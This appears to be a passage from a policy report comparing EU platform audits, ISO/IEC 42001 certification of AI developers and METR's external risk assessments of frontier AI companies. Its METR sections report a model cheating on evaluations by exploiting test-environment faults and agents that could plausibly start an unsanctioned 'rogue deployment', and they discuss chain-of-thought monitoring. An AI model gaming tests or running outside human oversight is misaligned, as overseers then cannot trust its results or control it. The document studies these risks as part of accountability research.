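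FTI also looked at who had power inside X. It found that compliance staff had struggled to assert their authority, and it saw too little evidence that senior managers took part in decisions about risk. These are useful findings about a management system that an outsider could not have made by using the website.

In the second round, BDO gave favourable conclusions on whether X kept its risk assessment documents and on its compliance staff and managers. But it gave no conclusion on the risk assessment itself or the measures to reduce risk, so its report could not show whether X had made the assessment more rigorous or the measures effective.

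### Who decides what is effective

Auditors need criteria for judging compliance, but the Act often states its requirements only in general terms. Platforms must act "promptly" or "without undue delay", suspend users who offend "frequently", and take "effective" measures. Under the Commission's rules, auditors must base their criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance.

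EY copied the text of each obligation into its report on Facebook and added the company's own definition where there was one. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined "without undue delay" for decisions on users' complaints as 72 hours. Its threshold for frequently posting illegal content was seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user for 24 hours in the country concerned. Holznagel considered that threshold surprisingly lenient, but found no case in which EY had called any of Facebook's definitions too weak.

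The arrangement resembles PwC's use of criteria written by Facebook's managers, but here the law sets its own standard. Holznagel argued that an auditor who adopts the company's reading of the Act is no longer checking compliance with the Act. In his view, the Commission's rules let auditors use a company's measurements without accepting its interpretation. The rules are less clear than that. Under them, an auditor who doubts a company's benchmarks should still conclude "positive with comments" if the company meets them, and that counts as compliance. But the Commission also expects an auditor who examines the protection of children to understand what an appropriate measure would be for that service.

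The auditors can reply that they are not judges. If each firm developed its own reading of the law, similar conduct might pass at one company and fail at another. Holznagel accepted that audits would become more subjective, but thought that competing interpretations would help to settle what the law means. FTI's audit of X showed that an auditor can partly assess compliance without a legal theory. To decide whether X's terms were in clear language, FTI ran readability tests and judged that an average 12- or 13-year-old could understand them.

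The second-round results are what one would expect if vague duties are hard to fail. Auditors gave negative conclusions to 43% of services on Article 16(5), which requires a platform to tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, 9% of conclusions were negative, 43% were positive with comments, and in 17% of cases the auditor did not reach a conclusion. It seems unlikely that this gap arises because platforms are much better at reducing systemic risks, such as those to elections, than at sending notifications. KPMG linked the many comments to the broad and subjective interpretation of the risk obligations, and wanted more guidance.

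Auditors can also miss a breach by reading a requirement narrowly. Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Facebook and Instagram had one, but campaigners complained that users' choice of it did not last. According to Holznagel, EY did not mention this as a problem. Fabbri (2026) reports in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that a court case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom later forced Meta to change both services' interfaces in the Netherlands.

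### Recommender systems that keep changing

Platforms update their recommender systems constantly, so a test in March may not describe the system that people used in September. Under the Commission's rules, auditors should therefore design tests that allow for recurrent updates and personalised results, and their samples should reflect changes to the service during the year. The rules suggest experiments in simulated environments, automated collection of data from the live service, and deliberate attempts to defeat its protections. They also mention chat functions based on large language models, for which auditors should start with the company's controls and choose tests according to how strong those controls are.

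EY did much less at YouTube. It inspected the recommender system's documentation and code and confirmed that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published. This checked the company's description of the system, and EY expressly gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may repeat their programmers' biases. KPMG made a similar statement about TikTok, and Deloitte about LinkedIn. Holznagel replied that these problems are reasons to examine an algorithm.

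X added an option that doesn't use profiling to one of its recommender systems too late in the audit for FTI to test it properly. BDO's report included the usual warning that its findings might not hold in the future.

Between 13% and 25% of auditors' conclusions on the two articles specifically about recommender systems were negative in the first round, and none were in the second. But these articles only require a platform to explain the main parameters of these systems and offer users a choice, so a company could meet both requirements and still run a system that promotes harmful material. KPMG also found that no platform's controls over these systems were mature enough for the auditor to rely on them alone.

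### The Commission's decision against X

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found X in breach of three obligations and fined it €120 million. FTI's audit covered the year to 23 August 2024, when much of the conduct took place.

| Obligation | FTI's finding | The Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Not to deceive users through the design of the service | Controls against deceptive design were insufficient | Breach, because paying users got a "verified" checkmark without a meaningful identity check |
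| To keep a public, searchable archive of advertisements | X complied, but searching might be impractical | Breach, because the archive was neither properly searchable nor reliable |
| To give researchers access to public data | None in its summary of main findings | Breach, because X charged for access, then rejected nearly all applicants |

If the Commission was right about the archive, FTI's conclusion was wrong. FTI had noticed that users could not search several countries at once, but treated this as an inconvenience and recommended an improvement. The Commission considered the archive's purpose and found that nobody could use it to discover an unknown campaign, because users had to name an advertiser before searching. According to Fabbri, the Commission also found that X had artificially delayed every report by three minutes and 20 seconds, even empty ones. A French research institute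 found that only 58% of the advertisements shown to a sample of users were in the archive.

An auditor could have checked all of this without secret information, by timing a few searches, or by recording some advertisements and looking for them in the archive later. FTI also had a warning, because the Commission had issued its preliminary findings against X on 12 July 2024, six weeks before FTI finished. X cited the audit's conclusions in its defence, but the Commission still found a breach.

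FTI deserves some credit on deceptive design, because it found that X had no established way to look for manipulative features. But its summary of that finding does not mention the checkmarks, which were by then the best-known example. The Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for verified status. X had approved no researchers' applications for access before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May. FTI had listed the obligation on researchers' access as part of its audit, so the omission from its main findings is hard to explain.

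BDO's audit left out ten obligations, including all three at issue here, so it cannot be judged right or wrong about them. The same is true of KPMG's first audit of TikTok, which gave no conclusion on the advertising archive. BEUC's *DSA enforcement decision against X and TikTok commitments good news for consumers* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitments to make its advertising more transparent.

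One company and three obligations are too few to estimate how often auditors are wrong. The Commission also pursues cases where it already suspects a breach, so its decisions can reveal a mistaken "positive" but cannot show how many positives are correct. The decision did not deal with X's risk assessment, so FTI's harshest findings remain unconfirmed. The Commission itself can be wrong, and the EU's courts can overturn its decisions.

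### Secrecy and the third round

Even this comparison depended partly on a leak. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the Commission's unpublished decision in January 2026. The Commission published it months later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

The Commission also refused a request for X's risk assessment report, arguing that disclosure could undermine the purpose of the independent audit then under way. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, disagreed with the Commission's presumption against disclosure and regretted that it had not followed her recommendation to assess the report for release. The Act links publication of a platform's risk assessment to completion of the audit, so the public normally sees the assessment and the audit report together, long after the company has done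 the assessment.

The Commission has made one vague duty more specific, though it has not changed the rules on criteria. In its July 2025 guidelines on protecting children, it no longer accepts a user's own statement of age as sufficient. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, auditors may use these guidelines as benchmarks in the third round, which covers 2025–26. The guidelines are not binding, so a company can still propose a weaker benchmark, and its auditor will have to decide whether to accept it. The third round will also cover new rules on researchers' access to non-public data and, for companies that signed it, a code of conduct on disinformation.

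## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates held by AI developers

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and the cloud businesses of Google and Amazon all hold certificates for it, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. Certification is voluntary, and AI developers usually publish little more than the fact that they passed, whereas the EU requires large platforms to publish their audit reports.

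*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a certificate does not mean that any particular AI system is safe, lawful or fair. A certificate also does not offer reasonable or limited assurance, because certifiers do not use those levels.

### What the standard requires

The company first decides which of its activities the management system covers and records this in a scope statement. The scope can include all of its AI work or a single product. The company then sets criteria for acceptable risk and assesses the risks of its AI systems against them. It must also consider how those systems could affect individuals and society.

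The company chooses controls to reduce the risks. An annex to the standard lists controls to consider. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability in applications built on language models, groups them under policy, roles, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, transparency and relations with third parties. The company can leave out a control if it explains why, and can add its own. It records these choices in a statement of applicability. An outsider needs this document to tell which controls the company claims to have.

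The company must also check that the system works. Internal auditors examine it at planned intervals, and senior managers review the results. When someone finds a fault, the company has to correct it and deal with the cause. If a team released a model without a required test, for example, the company would have to run the test, find out how the team had been able to skip it, and prevent that from happening again.

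### How a company gets its certificate

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and issue certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited the audit firm Schellman. Schellman says in its *ISO Certificate Directory* that it was the first certifier ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. The UK's accreditation service did not accredit its first certifier for the standard, BSI, until January 2026.

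Ontra, a software company with a certificate, explains that the certifier audits a company in two stages. In the first, it reviews the documents and the design of the management system. In the second, it examines whether the controls work in practice, typically by interviewing staff and inspecting records. If the certifier finds a major fault, it must confirm that the company has corrected it before issuing a certificate. For a minor fault, it only has to accept the company's plan to correct it. But the certifier has to return every year for a surveillance audit of part of the system, whereas Transport Canada could leave MMA's plan unchecked. The certificate lasts three years, and the company needs a fuller audit to renew it.

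These steps come from the general rules for certifiers of management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of them. A certifier must not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also must not do their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection".

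Every auditor must know about AI, and the team must understand the technology it is auditing and be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the part of the management system responsible. The certifier must also decide what expertise each client's work demands, so a careful one would include someone who can judge whether a test would reveal that a model helps people make biological weapons. But the standard describes technical fields in broad terms, such as computer vision or natural language processing, and a certifier could read this as allowing a team without such a person.

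### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025 and named Schellman as the certifier. It called the certificate "independent validation" that the company had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Schellman certified the company about six months before ISO and the IEC published the AI-specific rules for certifiers.

The announcement does not give the certificate's scope. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the scope, according to an international registry consulted in July 2026, includes the Claude language models, their deployments and "AI Research & Development activities supporting the above services". The paper adds that the statement of applicability, dated 31 July 2025, is not public. Schellman has probably updated the certificate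 since first issuing it, because the statement is dated later than the announcement.

Other public sources add little. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms that the certificate exists but does not state its scope. Anthropic invites customers to request copies of its compliance documents through an online portal. It has not announced how many records Schellman examined or what faults, if any, it found.

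The scope probably covers training, since Anthropic could not offer Claude without it, and the tests Anthropic runs on models before releasing them. It is less clear whether the scope covers internal use. If Anthropic trained a model, used it for months to write code and run experiments, and never sold access to it, this could count as research supporting Claude, or it could fall outside the scope because the model never became part of a service. This matters because Bodkin and colleagues point to recent incidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI involving models that the companies had not released.

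Even if the certificate's scope includes severe-risk testing, the certifier need not repeat the tests. It can check that Anthropic planned them, ran them and acted on the results. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page on its safety practices, lists the certificate separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, the two documents that set out how it handles catastrophic risks. The page also describes such certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". A reader could take this to mean that Schellman had judged the thresholds in those two documents, but the scope that Bodkin and colleagues report mentions neither document.

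OpenAI's certificate also comes from Schellman. Bodkin and colleagues report that it covers the management system supporting the development and deployment of OpenAI's models and products. This wording is clearer than Anthropic's in covering the development of models that OpenAI never releases, but it is debatable whether use by OpenAI's own staff counts as deployment. OpenAI gives the certificate little publicity. The table in its *Product compliance status* (2026) lists security and privacy audits but not this certificate, and the introduction to its *Trust Portal* names four other ISO standards.

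According to Microsoft, its certificate covers two products, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and customers can review the audit report as well as the certificate. The certifier, Mastermind, is accredited by a different body, the International Accreditation Service (Microsoft, 2025).

| Company | Certifier | Reported scope | Access to details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Schellman | Claude models, their deployments and supporting research | Compliance documents on request; statement of applicability not public |
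| OpenAI | Schellman | Development and deployment of models and products | Statement of applicability not public |
| Microsoft | Mastermind | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Certificate and audit report on a customer portal |

A customer can learn more about how Microsoft runs an office assistant than about how Anthropic or OpenAI manages the development of its most capable models.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

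ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have criteria for acceptable risk but lets the company choose them. Suppose two developers each find that a new model would give a novice some help in making a dangerous pathogen. One company's rules forbid the release, while the other's allow it if staff monitor how people use the model. If each company assesses the risk, records its decision, gets the right manager's approval and does what it decided, both can hold valid certificates.

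A certifier could fault a company for having no risk criteria, ignoring them, or setting criteria that contradict its own AI policy, but not merely for accepting more risk than a rival. A developer can also change its criteria while certified. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and a certifier could check whether the company had managed such a change properly without deciding whether the new policy was strict enough.

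The standard leaves this choice open because it has to suit very different organisations. The Danish company Auditdata, for instance, has a certificate for using AI to support software development and consulting. A risk limit written for that work would be useless for a frontier model. Regulators can set stricter requirements for particular uses, and European standards bodies have written a separate standard for providers of high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act. CEPA explains that companies following this separate standard will be presumed to comply with the law once the European Commission recognises it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give them that presumption.

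### Power's critique of auditing

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known argument against relying on audits of this kind in *The Audit Society* (1997). Watching an organisation's work directly is expensive, and auditors often lack the expertise to do it, so they check the organisation's own system of control. The organisation learns to produce the records they want to see. The public may then be reassured by the audit even though no outsider has looked closely at the work. Meanwhile, staff spend time on records that they could have spent on the work itself.

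In ISO/IEC 42001 certification, an accreditation body checks the certifier, which checks whether the developer's managers and internal auditors are checking the people who test its models. Only the testers have to look at a model. If they use a poor test but document it well, everyone above them could do their job properly and still miss the problem.

Defenders of management systems can reply that organised processes prevent failures even if the auditor never sees the work. A company that assigns someone to run a test, records the result and investigates every omission will probably omit fewer tests. Managers who expect an audit next year also have a reason to keep the process going. MMA's unread safety manual supports Power's warning about systems that exist only on paper. But auditors discovered the problem by talking to the railway's staff, so a management system audit can expose such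 systems.

Another option is to audit more of the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without help from AI. If they cannot explain the work, the company pauses its development and any release that depends on it until they can. A company could add these audits to its ISO/IEC 42001 controls. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits. If a tenth of all pieces of work would fail, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. The proposal still needs a developer willing to try it, and passing an audit would show that staff understand the research but would not guarantee that it is safe.

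### What happened when workplaces certified their safety systems

Researchers have tested whether certification improves workplace safety, where failures are common enough to count. OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a standard for managing occupational health and safety. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it did not require any particular level of performance, as a speaker pointed out on *The Future in Focus*, a podcast from the certifier LRQA.

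For *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (2024), Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel combined 1995 to 2016 records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual US workplaces. The sample included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Prioritizing people*.

Comparing injuries at certified and uncertified workplaces would not show whether certification improved safety, because safer workplaces might be more likely to seek it. The study found that workplaces that adopted the standard already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones before certification. A buyer could therefore use the certificate to pick out suppliers that are safer on average, even if certification itself had no effect on safety.

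Viswanathan and colleagues estimated the effect of certification by using propensity score matching to pair certified workplaces with uncertified ones that, given their characteristics, were about equally likely to seek certification. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. If injuries fell from 20 to 14 a year at certified workplaces and from 20 to 18 at their matches, for example, the estimated effect would be four fewer injuries a year rather than six, because the other two would probably have been avoided without certification.

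Although the standard regulates only processes, certification reduced the total number of injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24%.

Matching cannot fully account for changes that the data do not record. For example, a company might appoint a better safety manager who both seeks certification and prevents injuries. Certified workplaces might also have become less willing to report injuries. This is less likely if, as BSI says, the reductions were similar for injuries of different severity, since serious injuries are harder to hide. BSI sells certification, so it has an interest in the result, but university researchers produced the estimates.

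The study counts against the strongest version of Power's critique, that such systems produce paperwork and leave the work unchanged, but it does not refute his point about what auditors look at. A workplace usually adopts better procedures at about the time it hires a certifier, so the study cannot separate the effect of the procedures from that of the audits. The same procedures might have prevented most of the same injuries without a certifier.

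Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found safety gains at 211 publicly listed US manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, so that a problem in one part quickly affects others. This suggests that formal procedures can work in complicated organisations. But sales growth, labour productivity and profitability also improved, so some of the companies may have been improving their management in general.

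### Why the result may not carry over to AI

Workplace injuries are frequent enough for managers to learn which procedures work. If people keep slipping on the same floor, managers can change the surface and see whether injuries become less frequent. A developer that has never had a severe failure gets no such feedback on its release threshold, so it could follow a bad threshold perfectly for years.

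Repeating the study with catastrophic AI failures would also be practically impossible. If researchers followed equal numbers of certified and uncertified developers, they would need to observe about 640 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in failures at the usual 5% significance level. If uncertified developers averaged one failure every fifty years, this would take more than 35,000 company-years of observation, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

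Workplace safety managers also know most of the hazards in advance, such as falls, machinery and chemicals, and have well-tested ways of controlling them. AI developers are still discovering what their models can do, so their risk assessments may omit the worst risk. A 20% reduction is valuable when it means fewer injuries across hundreds of workplaces, but it would offer little reassurance if 80% of a risk of mass casualties remained.

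Researchers could instead count smaller, more frequent failures, such as skipped tests, misconfigured test environments, or staff with access to models they should not be able to use. If certified developers had fewer of these than similar uncertified ones, and the gap grew after certification, that would be evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 changes how they work. Developers would have to report these failures consistently and would need time to build up a record, because accredited certification to the standard began only in 2024–25.

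## METR's assessment of four AI companies and the limits of confidentiality

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, test their most capable internal models, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR published its findings on 19 May. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier can confirm that a developer tested its models without testing any itself, but METR ran its own tests and formed its own view of the danger. It needed the companies' consent to do this, and it has described in some detail what it gave up in return.

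PwC earned fees from Facebook, but METR does not accept payment for its assessments. METR relies mainly on donations, which it cannot take from employees of frontier AI companies. It also makes significant use of free access to the companies' models. METR would therefore lose little income by offending a company, but it could lose the access it needs to assess anything the company has not released.

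### Why METR assessed companies

Evaluators usually examine one model around the time of its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead covers the AI agents that the four companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as writing and running code, with some independence.

METR was concerned with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A company's staff may use a model for months before any customer does, so a test at release can come too late. The risk also depends on the company's security and monitoring, which apply to many models at once. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR called periodic assessments of a company much more promising for these risks than assessments of single models at release.

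This approach also covers models that a company never releases, which the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may leave out.

### How the pilot worked

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Each company also filled in a questionnaire and supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR combined this with public sources, incidents the companies had reported to it privately, and its own work, which included eight open-ended challenge tasks.

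METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report on all four. METR sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication. They had no right to approve it, but METR made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

METR organised its evidence under means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

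Unlike an auditor, METR did not use either of the accountants' levels of assurance, and "plausibly" is a much looser word than accountants would accept in a positive opinion. METR also judged the risk itself rather than whether each company's safety management worked as designed. But it chose its own questions, so no company could get a good result by writing an easy benchmark, as Facebook could with PwC.

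### What METR gave up

METR let any company leave the pilot without public notice until that company approved the use of its non-public information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could have read METR's findings about it and then withdrawn. Readers would not know if a fifth company had done so. Even if no company left, the option to leave gave the companies more leverage in any argument over wording.

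The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement. It did not note the removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected some decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and contested redactions only when it had relatively strong reasons. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful auditor would leave out such claims anyway, but one who fears losing access may demand stronger proof for criticism than for praise.

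METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers could learn that monitoring systems varied in quality, but this did not help them identify the company with the worst one. The UK's National Audit Office similarly withheld individual departments' results.

METR stood by its conclusions but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, which seems a fair description. The admissions make the conclusions easier to trust because readers know which kinds of information are likely to be missing.

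### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

METR usually worked under worse terms than the pilot's. In June 2026, for example, a month after publishing the four-company report, METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what METR wrote.

METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting faults in the test environment. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

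METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores OpenAI had given it. According to METR, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have blocked METR's judgment about automated research.

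OpenAI does not appear to have abused its position. OpenAI and METR informally understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, and METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But readers have to rely on that understanding, because the contract did not guarantee it. METR warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The second round

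METR tentatively planned to run a similar process with the companies in late 2026. By November its website listed a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October, but those dates match an assessment of Anthropic alone. The site listed no second report on all four companies. METR has since investigated an incident at OpenAI and agreed to work inside that company too.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is narrower than the pilot. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's AI development. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the test scores of internal models, and let it interview Anthropic staff.

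Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused much of the acceleration.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

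### What the evaluator may see

Canada's special examiners and the EU's platform auditors have a legal right to information, but METR had only what each company agreed to provide, so its access has varied greatly between engagements. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and described their work as relatively lightweight.

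Wider access can change an evaluator's conclusions. METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times during the assessment as METR received more detailed information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic had put its acceleration at 1.7 times in a document about one of its models. METR's figure was higher because it included data on newer models that Anthropic had not released. An evaluator who had seen only the released models would probably have reported a lower figure.

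Even with access to a model, an evaluator cannot check some facts about how the company made it. In the pilot, METR judged that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, based partly on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained this reasoning to look legible. An evaluator would need training records to check such a statement. Without them, the evaluator is in much the same position as PwC was when it questioned Facebook's managers.

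When a company refuses a request, METR can't cite rules on scope limitations as accountants can. If the company permits it to publish a report, METR can describe the gap there.

### What the evaluator may publish

METR's agreements gave the companies very different powers over publication.

| METR's work | Published | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of four companies | May 2026 | Could remove its own non-public information or leave silently, but could not veto the public report |
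| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
| Assessment of Anthropic's acceleration | November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

The terms gave Anthropic a veto in October, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. In November, Anthropic had no such control over METR's main conclusions, but it redacted far more. A contract that looks restrictive can still result in a complete report if the company doesn't use its powers, while a less restrictive one can leave readers with little evidence.

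A favourable report from an honest evaluator is just as believable when the company could have blocked the whole report. If METR found a model safe enough and said so, OpenAI's unused right to block a bad finding does not change what METR found. But blocking reports distorts the overall record. Suppose evaluators carry out 20 evaluations, five have unfavourable results, and the companies block four of those. The public then sees 16 reports, one of them unfavourable, and puts the rate of unfavourable results at 6% instead of 25%.

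A company's right to remove parts of a report can distort a single finding more seriously, because the company may remove the worst evidence and leave text that looks favourable. The evaluator can avoid misleading readers by refusing to publish a conclusion that the full evidence does not support, or by warning them that something important is missing.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. An unnamed person familiar with past dealings said that information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. The evaluator and the company may therefore disagree in good faith about a redaction.

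### What readers can infer from a redaction statement

Readers can learn from a redaction statement whether the company removed anything and how much any removal matters. In the four-company report, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Readers can infer that METR, which had seen the removed material, thought its conclusions did not need it, but not that the companies removed nothing or only neutral material. What counts as "important" also depends on the reader. A fact about one company's weak monitoring might not affect a conclusion about the industry, but matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust that company.

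To judge redactions, the evaluator must also have seen both the redacted and unredacted versions. Anthropic provided both drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). However, a company doesn't need to redact evidence that it never includes in a draft. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, noted that there were no specific redactions to comment on. A reader who saw only that statement would have thought Anthropic more open than it was, because the company had relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

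Anthropic's public and private risk reports for August 2026 show what readers of the public version can miss. According to the consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

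The public statement was therefore defensible but gave a more confident impression than Anthropic's own analysis supported. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models concerned was low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only someone with access to the private evidence could have made that criticism with any confidence.

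The November statement is the most candid of them, but it leaves readers least able to check its conclusions. Readers know that most of the best evidence is missing, that METR's team disagreed among themselves, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence. Another expert might have interpreted the same data differently, but outsiders cannot examine it.

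Readers of a company's accounts can trust an audit without seeing the auditor's working papers because accountants share detailed standards and long experience of what goes wrong. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for this kind of trust. In her view, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. She therefore thinks researchers have to see and argue about the evidence before anyone can write good standards for auditing it.

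This argument is convincing for questions such as how fast AI is accelerating research, which METR's staff disagreed about. It applies less to simple factual questions, such as whether a company ran a required test before release. An auditor could answer those without publishing the records, and most readers would have little reason to check.

### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have good security reasons for keeping some evidence private. A description of how to defeat a company's monitoring could help an attacker, and an evaluator that holds several rivals' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two of its own security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR found attackers systematically probing its systems and trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers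 obtained no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses.

METR tries to limit this risk by restricting what each staff member can see. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a restricted group at METR may see. An evaluator can also reduce the risk by reading the evidence on the company's own computers. Security is therefore a better reason for controlling where evidence is kept than for withholding it from the evaluator altogether.

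Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the November redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the exact causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

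His safety argument is reasonable, but it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest. Any company would want to keep its most productive methods from competitors, even if it had no safety concerns, so readers cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it another reason to care how outsiders saw its progress.

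The case for secrecy is stronger for methods than for results. METR could withhold how much compute Anthropic had used and still report that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It could also say that a monitoring system was weak without explaining how to get past it. A company that wants to remove the result too should have to give a better reason than that it might interest a competitor.

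### Possible remedies

One remedy is to give a regulator the full report and publish a shorter version. The regulator can then act on evidence the public cannot see, as the FTC did when it used Protiviti's findings against Facebook. But this works only if the regulator has the expertise to understand the report and asks the right questions, and the FTC's published questions about PwC's reports were narrow. Lawmakers also have to decide who settles disputes over the public version. Illinois has its own redaction rules on this.

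A second evaluator could read the redacted evidence under secure conditions and publish whether it agreed with the first. This would be particularly useful for the November assessment, because the main doubt was about how to interpret the data, not whether METR had reported it honestly. It would expose Anthropic's secrets to a few more people, but not to its competitors. The second evaluator would need to be free to disagree in public, and should not depend on Anthropic for its next project.

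Evaluators can also say more precisely what they did not check. METR's table of missing evidence is a good model because readers can see which conclusions depend on that evidence. A careful evaluator would distinguish between evidence the company refused to provide, evidence the evaluator saw but could not publish, and questions the evaluator had no time to examine. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with another evaluator, Apollo Research, has similar terms. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will list questions it could not assess, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

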